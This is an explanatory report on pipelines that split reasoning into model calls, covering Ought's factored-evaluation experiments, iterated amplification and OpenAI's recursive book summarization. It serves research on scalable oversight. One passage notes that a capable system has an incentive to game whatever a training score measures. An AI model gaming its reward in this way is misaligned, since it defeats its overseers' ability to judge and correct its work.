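# Language-model decomposition pipelines for open-ended reasoning

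## What it means to split a reasoning task into parts

A language-model decomposition pipeline is a program that splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a language model separately, and combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The idea developed in AI safety research in the late 2010s under the name factored cognition, the hypothesis that workers who never see the whole problem can do hard thinking through many small, mostly independent pieces of work. Software engineers now use such pipelines routinely. Most of the evidence about them comes from tasks where somebody can check the answer. People would also like to use them to judge whether an argument in ethics is good or whether a definition captures a concept. Nobody can look up those answers, and it isn't obvious how much of the evidence applies to these questions.

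### Calls, context windows and pipelines

A language model takes in text and continues it. One round of this is a call, and calls do not share a memory. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers using Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so a program must resend the entire conversation each time to continue it. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a few minutes.) Statelessness is convenient for pipeline builders because they can decide exactly what information about the problem each call receives.

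The context window is the amount of text a model can take in during one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, and counts the model's own reply towards it, along with any reasoning the model writes first. Most of the company's current models have windows of a million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That is roughly 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. One of the older reasons for splitting a task, that the material would not fit, is therefore much weaker now. Length can still be a reason to split a task, since accuracy and recall fall as the window fills up.

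The usual alternative to a pipeline is a single pass, in which one call gets the whole task and answers it. The model may first write out its reasoning in one continuous text, called a chain of thought. A chain of thought can also contain subquestions, so subquestions alone don't make a pipeline. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes both a single-call and a multi-call method that use subquestions. In the first, the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another, with the original question in its context throughout. In the second, called factored decomposition, the model starts by listing subquestions, some of which refer to the answers of others. The program sends each ready subquestion to a fresh call containing nothing else about the problem. The model then fills the answers into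 the remaining subquestions, drops or rewrites some, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough. A last call answers the original question from the collected subquestions and answers.

The pipeline uses fresh calls so that if a user hints at a preferred answer in the original question, the hint cannot sway the calls that never receive it. This protection is only partial, because the last call sees the original question and can still disregard answers that conflict with the hint.

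### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

The idea predates the language models that now carry it out and began as a thought experiment about people. Ought, a non-profit that later tested the idea with human participants, describes the thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look things up, calculate and weigh a few considerations, but you could not learn enough about an unfamiliar branch of physics to say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. Each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on.

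With two levels of helpers, 10,101 people, including you, work a total of about 2,500 hours. That is more than a working year, but only 15 minutes pass for you. At the bottom of the tree are leaf tasks, which someone answers directly without delegating further. Every level above has composition steps, in which someone answers a larger question from the answers to its parts. Adding helpers doesn't give anyone more time to understand the problem. You still have only 15 minutes to think of useful subquestions about supersymmetry and make sense of the replies. Ought left open the question of which tasks this method couldn't solve.

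People worried about AI safety care about splitting a task into parts partly because it lets a supervisor check the steps, not only the result. The standard way to train a system is to reward results that score well, and Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two objections to relying on it. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the results arrive too late to train on. A capable enough system also has an incentive to game whatever the score measures. Ought's example of supervising steps instead is a person trying to find out whether iron supplements would do them good. They pin down the question, search for studies, check whether each study's participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable, discard the studies that fail, and summarize the rest. Someone can inspect any of these steps without already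 knowing whether iron supplements work.

Small steps are also easier to imitate. Training a model to deliberate requires data on people deliberating, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get it was to record people taking explicit actions while seeing little context.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made imitation of this kind the core of a training method called iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert receives a question, asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before posing the next, and then writes an answer. The model trains on the answers the expert produced with its help. At first the model's replies are noise, so the expert effectively works alone, and the model learns the simple answers the expert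 can give unaided. The expert can then use the model for those and answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. At each stage the expert and model together are a little better than the model alone, and the model trains toward their level. The tree of subquestions serves only to produce training data. The finished model answers in a single pass, possibly by a quite different route, whereas a pipeline still splits the question into parts when it is used.

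The 2018 experiments were deliberately simple, using five toy problems whose answers a computer can work out exactly. One problem was to say where an item ends up after a given reshuffling σ of up to 64 items is applied many times. Since σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), a question about 32 applications becomes two questions about 16. Hand-written code split the questions in place of the human expert. The resulting models learned almost as fast as models trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. That result compares two ways of training. Christiano and colleagues also compared the model working alone with the model working with a coordinator on the reshuffling problem. The model alone was always less accurate, as one would expect, since it is trained to imitate the coordinated version. They say explicitly that the experiments do not address whether people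 can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Three choices in every pipeline

Anyone who builds a pipeline has to decide who writes the decomposition, what each worker sees, and how to combine the answers.

A designer can write the decomposition in advance, as in the iron example, or leave it to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* mainly distinguishes workflows, in which models follow code paths written by a programmer, from agents, in which models direct their own process. It recommends letting a coordinating model split the task when nobody can predict the subtasks, for example when a change to a program may touch two files or twenty. A fixed split is easier to inspect and behaves the same way every time, but its quality depends on how well the designer understood the problem before seeing it.

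The second choice is how much of the task each worker sees. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a companion post to the 2018 paper, splits the job of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. Two workers can handle the first two parts without seeing each other's work, but the third part needs both of their reports. If the designer forgets to include it, no worker can notice the omission, because none of them sees the whole network. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, it was instead the coordinator who worked from fragments, while the model received the full set of facts.

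Sometimes a line of code can combine the answers, for example by counting votes or requiring every check to pass. Otherwise another model call, or a person, has to read the answers and form a view. Christiano and colleagues discuss a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. Workers can estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, but somebody then has to make value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh one benefit against another. Christiano and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from cases like this, which is that where no external measure of a good answer exists, the way the expert splits the question and combines the replies defines what a good answer is. This makes the method attractive for training on such tasks, but it also means there is no independent standard for detecting a bad decomposition.

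### Verifiable tasks and conceptual questions

How much that matters depends on the kind of question. A task is verifiable if someone can check its answer against a known answer, a source text, a test or a proof. For example, writing a function that sorts a list is verifiable because someone can run the function and check its output.

For the other kind this report follows Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, whose definition accompanies a collection of philosophical critiques that they rated by hand.

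*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a standard example.

Being hard to answer or slow to check does not make a question conceptual. Whether a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers exists is a very hard question, but it is not conceptual, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a transit system will meet its ridership forecast is not conceptual either, because one can wait ten years and find out.

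Many subjects mix the two. In voting theory, one can prove whether a list of requirements for a voting rule is consistent, but which requirements the rule *ought* to meet is a conceptual question. A pipeline for choosing a voting rule would have leaf tasks of both kinds, and good performance on the first kind would be little evidence of good performance on the second.

Cooper and colleagues think that conceptual questions can still be split into parts, because evaluating an argument about utilitarianism, for example, is easier than deciding whether utilitarianism is true. They admit that this is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, though opposing sides often agree on which arguments matter.

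### The same method on two questions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues quote a question from HotpotQA, a test made up of multi-step questions: did the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? The question is fairly easy to split. One call finds the number for LostAlone, another finds it for Guster, and a line of code compares them. A careful designer might add a date, since bands change their line-ups. But the test has an answer key, so the designer can tell when the pipeline gets the question wrong, then check the two lookups to find out which number was off or whether the missing date caused the error.

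Another reasoning task is to judge whether John Stuart Mill's proof of utilitarianism succeeds. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness. Mill gives a short, much-criticized proof of it in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He writes that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He then argues that because each person desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is therefore a good to all persons taken together.

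A designer might well write three subquestions: (1) Do people desire happiness? (2) If people desire something, does it follow that it is desirable? (3) If each person's happiness is a good to that person, is the general happiness a good to everyone? The composition rule requires a yes to all three. Split this way, the proof seems to fail at the second step, because "visible" means *able* to be seen, whereas "desirable", in ethics, means *worth* desiring. Atkinson describes this as the fallacy of deducing a value judgment from a purely factual statement, one of two fallacies that critics very commonly find in the proof.

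Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, reads the same lines as a deductively valid argument. On this reading, Mill uses a technical vocabulary and a theory that practical reasoning is always about means to ends. Where a chain of such reasons stops, "desirable" just means "desired", so the suspect step is a harmless repetition. Someone persuaded by this reading will need different subquestions: whether Mill held that theory, whether it is true, and whether his way of ranking goods by people's preferences can extend the argument from one person's happiness to everyone's.

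Mill says early in the book that he will not offer a strict proof, only considerations that might persuade a reasonable person. If so, validity is the wrong test, and one weak step should not be enough to reject the argument. The conclusion is also unclear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* entry points out that Mill used "utilitarianism" both for a theory of what is good and for a theory of which actions are right, and the argument might establish the first without the second. Alican's book-length defence of the proof discusses the rival interpretations of "desirable" separately from alternative formulations of the argument.

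So two pipelines could answer all their subquestions correctly and still return opposite verdicts on Mill. More careful workers would not help, because the disagreement is over what to ask them. A single pass also has to choose a reading, but it can revise that reading if a later sentence of Mill's fits it badly, which a worker given only one subquestion cannot do.

Isolation causes a related problem with objections. Cooper and colleagues imagine one person proposing utilitarianism and another objecting that it breaks down when amounts of happiness are infinite. The objection is sensible if the theory was stated without qualification, but nearly irrelevant if the proposer restricted it to finite cases. A worker who sees the objection without the restriction will overrate it, however well they reason about infinity.

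Another model call could choose the subquestions, and Ought notes that splitting a task is itself a subtask. This works for the two bands, because a bad split eventually produces a wrong answer that someone can catch. For Mill's proof, there is no agreed method for choosing the right subquestions and no list of correct ones to check against, so the extra call would have to answer another conceptual question.

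## People judge arguments one step at a time (2018–2020)

Ought wanted to know whether factored cognition works on anything harder than toy problems. Language models were too weak to act as workers in 2018, so it used people. By July 2018, it had run only informal trials in which one person worked through a whole tree of questions in Mosaic, its web app for splitting questions (Ought, 2018). Someone who writes every subquestion remembers the whole problem, so these trials couldn't show how much harder the work becomes when workers are isolated.

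In its December update, Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test with an answer key. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

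The 90-second limit also made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters of input and 400 of output, which isolate workers without rushing them. To keep the trees manageable, it added "oracles", participants who had the full background and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition works.

A parallel experiment dropped the tree structure. Volunteers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for the next person. In about 47 hours of work, they solved 4 of 40 puzzles. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so Ought couldn't say how many failures came from splitting the work.

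### From answering to evaluating

According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), until March 2019 its participants did factored generation, which means producing an answer in pieces. Ought then switched to factored evaluation, in which participants judge other people's finished answers in pieces. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, participants would say which of two proposed lists is better.

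One reason for the switch was that if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing those answers through a tree of small tasks. It is enough to be able to tell which answers are good. Evaluation is also often easier than generation. Ought's example is a Sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. (That example is a favourable one, since a Sudoku has explicit rules to check against. An argument in ethics does not.)

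Ought had also found that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interesting task. Ought could let oracles fill in most of a tree and let an adversary pick the branches where decomposition was most likely to fail, but that approach is close to factored evaluation.

The last reason is that developers can use people's judgments as a reward when training a model. Iterated amplification instead trains a model to imitate answers that people produced with help. The model never imitates perfectly, and a demonstration doesn't show which imperfect imitations are worse, whereas a judgment that one answer is better than another does.

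Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, explained the method in a June 2019 talk with the example of Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Two experts have read a long article about it. One says the plan would have failed because of fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. A judge who hasn't read the article can't choose between them. The judge asks for the best argument for one side and learns that a television programme built a boat from the material. The next question is how strong that argument is. Several steps down, someone only has to decide which of two quotations better answers whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. That choice is easy because their doubts are mentioned in one of the quotations.

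In the experiments that followed, the text was a music review from the website Pitchfork, and the judge could read at most 650 characters. One expert was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each again received two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations from the review.

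In October 2019, Ought said it had not shown that this works reliably. The trees were too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months, and the tree still had no answer at the top. Ought had also hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge from play, but many that players found relied on the rules of the game or on features of music reviews. It decided to design strategies itself and test them on much smaller trees.

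In the same update, Ought reported an early attempt to have a language model write the decompositions. It trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on examples of people splitting questions. On Complex Web Questions, a set of multi-step factual questions with known answers, a program used GPT-2 to write subquestions, looked them up on Google and combined the results, getting about 30% right. Ought gave no figure for GPT-2 answering in a single pass, so it is unclear what the splitting contributed. On estimation questions, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain species, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This measures imitation more than quality, because the human example divided the frog's volume by a cell's volume, and a model that divided the masses would have counted as wrong. Ought called both results weak initial evidence.

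### Claim trees about film reviews

Ought published its main experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Rachbach, Evans and colleagues. Ought dropped the rounds of questions and had experts write a short argument in advance.

An expert (an Ought employee) read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. Either way, they then argued for the claim with a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the root claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step, using only further quotations.

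Each tree came in three versions. The depth-0 version contained only the root claim. The depth-1 version added quotations for and against it, and the depth-2 version added subclaims between the root claim and the quotations.

Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. For the top step of a depth-2 tree, a judge read the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges read a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Each estimate was a credence, a probability from 0% to 100%. At least four people judged each step.

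An answer counted as correct if it matched the verdict of the expert who had read the whole review and written the claim. Answers can therefore be checked against a source text, although the answer key is one person's reading of that text. The 90% requirement should have removed most borderline cases.

Ought first reduced the credences for each step to a single number by taking a chosen percentile. The 25th percentile, for example, lies a quarter of the way up the ranked credences, so it gives extra weight to the sceptics. Ought then compared this number with a threshold. The claim counted as true if every step in the tree was above the threshold, and as false otherwise. Ought calls this a weakest-link rule.

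Suppose the root claim about gender relations rests on two subclaims, (A) that the women in the film make the important decisions and (B) that the film mocks the men who object. The tree has three steps, and four people judge each step. The subclaims and credences are invented, but the percentiles follow Ought's method.

| Step | Credences (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
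| From A and B to the root claim | 60, 80, 85, 90 | 60.6 | 75 |
| From quotations to A | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 55.6 | 70 |
| From quotations to B | 30, 40, 70, 90 | 30.3 | 37.5 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the step to B fails at 37.5%, so the root claim counts as false. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, all three steps pass and the root claim counts as true. Ought reports results for both settings.

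The rule treats every subclaim as necessary. If A alone were enough to show that the film is progressive, a weak case for B should do little harm, but the rule would still reject the claim. The rule can also be too lenient. Four steps with 60% credence each would all pass a 50% threshold, but if they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 13%.

### How well the judges did

The experts made 51 trees, and Ought analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. There were 2,722 judgments in total, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

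The depth-0 judgments tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence. They couldn't. The median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

In the best depth-2 result, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, and its recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was 0.42. Its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one.

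However, Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. Such fitting can make noise look like a result. When Ought applied the same procedure to the depth-0 judgments, made by people who had seen no evidence, it got an accuracy of 0.55 and a precision of 1.0. Three other settings for the depth-2 trees gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55, the last of which is no better than the depth-0 accuracy.

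The best setting used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With so few judgments per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest credence anyone gave. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and one very sceptical judge could get the claim rejected. The verdict therefore depends on who happens to judge a step and how many people do, and Ought had not kept the number of judgments per step constant.

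The judges found bad steps in some of the bad arguments. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false root claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim. In the other 16 trees with false root claims, no step scored that low. The judges also disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to be credulous, with average credences mostly above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false.

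It is unclear whether dividing the arguments helped. At depth 1, where a judge saw the root claim directly with its quotations, the best fitted accuracy was 0.65. The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49, so the comparison with depth 2 isn't exact. Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ. Judges also saw different amounts of text, up to 400 characters of quotations at depth 1 and up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals for the top step at depth 2.

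A better baseline would have been a judge who reads the entire depth-2 tree, the human equivalent of a single pass, but the experiment had no such condition. In debate, a related proposal in which two experts argue for opposite answers, judges normally see all the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The task and judges were different, so this result can't replace the missing comparison.

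### Evidence that disappears with the context

To find out what went wrong, Ought went through the errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It lists 9 false claims that the method accepted and 12 true ones that it rejected. (The precision it reports for this setting implies 8 false acceptances.)

Some quotations support a claim only until one reads the rest of the review. One false root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists rich "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, Ought describes such cases as

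P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q and gives S a credence above 60% is reasoning correctly, so more careful judges wouldn't help. The rebutting expert knew the context but could quote only about 200 characters to convey it. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context ran through the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long. Irony and figurative language made the problem worse, because the literal reading is often more plausible when a sentence stands alone.

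Reading the rest of a film review settles a question about it, but more context does not reliably settle a conceptual question. For example, people who have read all of Mill's *Utilitarianism* still disagree about what "desirable" means in his proof.

Other judges missed flaws that were visible in the step they were judging. One false root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. Of the four subclaims supporting it, two were about the reviewer's emphasis on the film's political content, one was about its politically charged reception, and one was about the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of them establishes that the reviewer was glad to see the political statement spread, though together they sound sufficient. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic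 treatment of history was spreading. The judges of the top step saw the root claim and all four subclaims, so they could have noticed the gap.

The rebutting expert may well have seen the problem but couldn't point it out with a quote, because no sentence in the review says that the subclaims fail to support the root claim. Missing evidence of this kind and overly complex steps each contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. The experts had broken the argument into steps, but judging those steps still required fine distinctions. In longer arguments, it's also possible that no single step reveals the flaw.

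True claims were sometimes rejected because the evidence for them was spread out. One paragraph of a film review describes the small cruelties that Ruth, a decent woman, puts up with, such as an old racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the book she is reading. The whole paragraph conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence does, so an expert who may use only a few short quotations can't make a convincing case. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 false rejections. Such evidence is presumably common in philosophy too, where an author may support a view by working through several cases without stating the premise they share.

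Some errors were not the judges' fault. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of the 12 false rejections. Ought also concluded that the root claim was not clearly false in 3 of the false acceptances and not clearly true in 5 of the false rejections. The answer counted as correct was therefore open to doubt in 8 of the 21 errors, even though the experts had picked claims they felt at least 90% sure about and anyone could consult the review. Such doubts would be much harder to resolve for philosophical arguments.

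### Remedies that Ought did not test

Ought proposed remedies for most of these problems. Rebuttals could be full claims, with their own quotations and rebuttals, so that an expert could write that nothing in the subclaims shows the reviewer was glad about the *political* statement. Experts could make each step simpler, which would require larger trees. Deeper trees would also leave more room for indirect evidence like that in the review about Ruth. Several people could check each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it, and judges could get better instructions and more practice. Ought had not tried any of these changes and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

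Letting rebuttals be claims seems the most promising remedy, because it directly addresses the banned-film error. Larger trees are less likely to help as long as the weakest-link rule stays. If each step of a good argument has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, an argument with 4 steps passes about 66% of the time and one with 20 steps only about 12%. Simpler steps would have to be much more reliable to make up for there being more of them.

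Ought also listed several flaws in the experiment. The experts were told to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best, and because they worked for Ought, they knew the experiment's purpose. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the results may be weak evidence about arguments that need longer inferences. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree and may have remembered what they had read, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments when people reported it. Ought suggested that future experiments might start with something even simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

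Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. By 2022 Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant for scientists. In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that August, staff explained that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. They said their findings had seemed brittle and heavily dependent on assumptions about the task.

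## Summarizing whole books from summaries of their parts (2021)

Ought's film reviews took only a few minutes to read. OpenAI worked with whole books and used a language model as the worker. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books that averaged more than 100,000 words, though the model could take in only 2,048 tokens per call.

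OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project mainly as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. As models take on harder tasks, people find it harder to judge the results. Books are a convenient test case because judging a summary properly normally requires reading the whole book.

### How the tree works

Ordinary code splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter boundaries or blank lines, and the model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The code then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes. This repeats, with up to eight summaries at a time, until only one is left. An average book has about 200 leaf tasks and 20 composition steps directly above them, usually with two more levels on top. Roughly 120,000 tokens shrink to at most 384, a ratio of about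 300 to 1.

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize without knowing who the characters are, so each call also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as will fit. For instance, the call that summarizes pages 5 and 6 receives those pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4. This makes the calls less isolated than Ought's judges were, but information only moves forward through the book, so page 300 can't affect the summary of page 5.

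Every task is to summarize some text, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for the leaf tasks and the level above, but a single model worked better.

Paid labelers first wrote demonstration summaries for tasks from the tree, and the model learned to imitate them. Later, the labelers compared summaries that the model had written for the same input. A reward model learned to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. On leaf tasks, a comparison took labelers about 1.8 minutes and a demonstration about 6.5. After the first 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, additional comparisons also improved the model far more than additional demonstrations did.

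The method is close to iterated amplification, and Christiano worked on both. One difference is that the finished system still needs the tree of summaries, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book in a single pass. That would have required a much larger context window.

### Judging a summary without the book

During training, labelers judged each summary only against its direct input, which was a passage from the book for a leaf task and the summaries from the level below for a composition step. If one of those summaries wrongly reported that the heroine got engaged, a higher summary that repeated this counted as accurate.

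The reason was mostly labeler time. Labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write a summary, together over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons on parts of books would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge how well a summary captures the corresponding passage of the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and consulting the original text whenever those summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. The models' short context windows were an obstacle, and this approach would also have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

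### The test on 40 books

A fair test needed people who had read the books, so Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books from 2020 on Goodreads. Each labeler wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's from 1 to 7. The two agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. The standard of quality is therefore the opinion of two informed readers. Others can check a summary's facts against the book, but how much weight each event deserves is partly a matter of taste.

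Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Labelers complained most about mixed-up characters and missing essential information. For example, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

Wu and colleagues had no single-pass baseline. GPT-3 could not process a whole book in one call, and they thought that training a model on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. They compared their best model with people and with a model trained only on demonstrations, which used the same tree and did significantly worse. The experiment shows that people can train a book summarizer while checking only small parts of its work, but not that splitting a book is better than processing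 it whole.

Recent books were necessary because GPT-3 had learned about older ones in training. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, the largest version of GPT-3 came close to or beat the best published results without being given any text or summary. Prior knowledge still affected summaries of the new books. The model added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to a summary of the prequel, in which they don't appear. A pipeline can limit the text a call receives but not what the model learned in training. Similarly, a worker given one famous sentence of Mill's may draw on all the other text about him in its training data.

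The final summaries also changed significantly when the code split the same book into passages at different points, even with the same model.

### Good steps, weaker whole

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the output of any individual task in the tree. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, since a reader of the book notices errors from every level, while a labeler who checks one step sees only the errors made there. As with the steps of Ought's claim trees, small losses multiply. If a fact had an 80% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, it would survive four rounds about 41% of the time. Factored evaluation runs the same risk if each judge compares a step only with the output of the step before it.

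Training on the upper levels appears to have done little to fix this. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model only on the first branch of each tree, which consists of one composition step and the leaf tasks below it and covers about a twentieth of a book. On whole books, this version did about as well as one trained on full trees.

This result is partly encouraging for oversight, because a model trained only on the openings of books could summarize entire ones. But it also means that supervising the higher levels brought no measurable benefit. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite being trained on more data. One possible reason is that the upper levels take flawed summaries as input, and labelers agreed with each other less when their input was incoherent. Another is that only about a third of the tasks in this phase of training were leaf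 tasks, although leaf tasks make up most of a real tree. Neither really explains why performance fell with more data, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

### A request for a dance

Splitting the book causes some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake with quotations from film reviews. Here the error also carries into the higher-level summaries, and no later step can correct it because none of them has the original text.

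Mystery novels are harder because a muddy boot in chapter 2 may turn out to be the decisive clue in chapter 30, but there is no reason to mention it when summarizing chapter 2 alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to choose the decomposition, as some systems have done since 2025, and perhaps go back to the boot once it matters.

They doubt that this would solve everything. Love or resentment can build up through small details spread over an entire novel, each too slight to include in a chapter summary. There is then no single right chapter to reread, and a theme that is obvious to anyone who reads the book can be lost at the lowest level of the tree.

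Philosophical books have similar problems. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. In the fourth, which contains the proof, he writes that virtue and even money can become part of a person's happiness. Either "happiness" has a wider meaning by then, or Mill is referring to the pleasure of being virtuous or rich. The proof depends on which meaning he intends, because he has to show that people ultimately desire only happiness.

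A summary of the earlier passage would report the definition of happiness, and a summary of the later one would report that virtue can be part of happiness. Both summaries would be accurate, but the composition step would then receive two sentences that use the word "happiness" and could easily merge them into one consistent doctrine. Even if the model detected a tension, it would no longer have Mill's wording to check whether the tension was real.

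Rereading the book reveals the mistake about the dance, but a labeler who had read all of *Utilitarianism* might still miss this one and give the tidy summary full marks.

Six of the 40 test books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, the only book that labelers classed as non-narrative, came second. Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence that fiction is harder to summarize. Nonfiction authors often state their main points and repeat them, which suits a summary tree. But a summary can be rated highly for reporting an author's conclusion even if it omits the step on which the argument depends.

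One remedy is to tell every worker what to look for. Wu and colleagues reran the tree on NarrativeQA with the question added to each call, and asked for a summary of relevant information wherever the passage didn't contain the answer. By their own count, 29 of 100 questions were then clearly answerable from the final text, compared with 10 when the workers had not seen the question. One could similarly ask every worker to record how Mill uses "happiness". But someone would first have to suspect that this word causes trouble, and readers usually suspect this only after seeing both chapters.

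### Putting the source back

Later systems often skip the training and prompt a model to carry out each step, which researchers call hierarchical merging. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to preserve the original wording by sending source passages up the tree. The composition step receives both the lower summaries and selected passages in their "support" versions, but only the passages in their "replace" versions.

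They tested this on court documents and on 194 novels published after 2022, using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The table shows results for the larger of two model sizes, with passages chosen by a program that extracts key sentences. The first column of figures gives a model judge's scores for how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary of the same novel. The second comes from checking by hand every claim in the summaries of one novel.

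| Method | Match with expert summaries (0–100) | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut to fit | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical merging | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging with passages as support | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merging with passages only | 23.5 | 48.8% |

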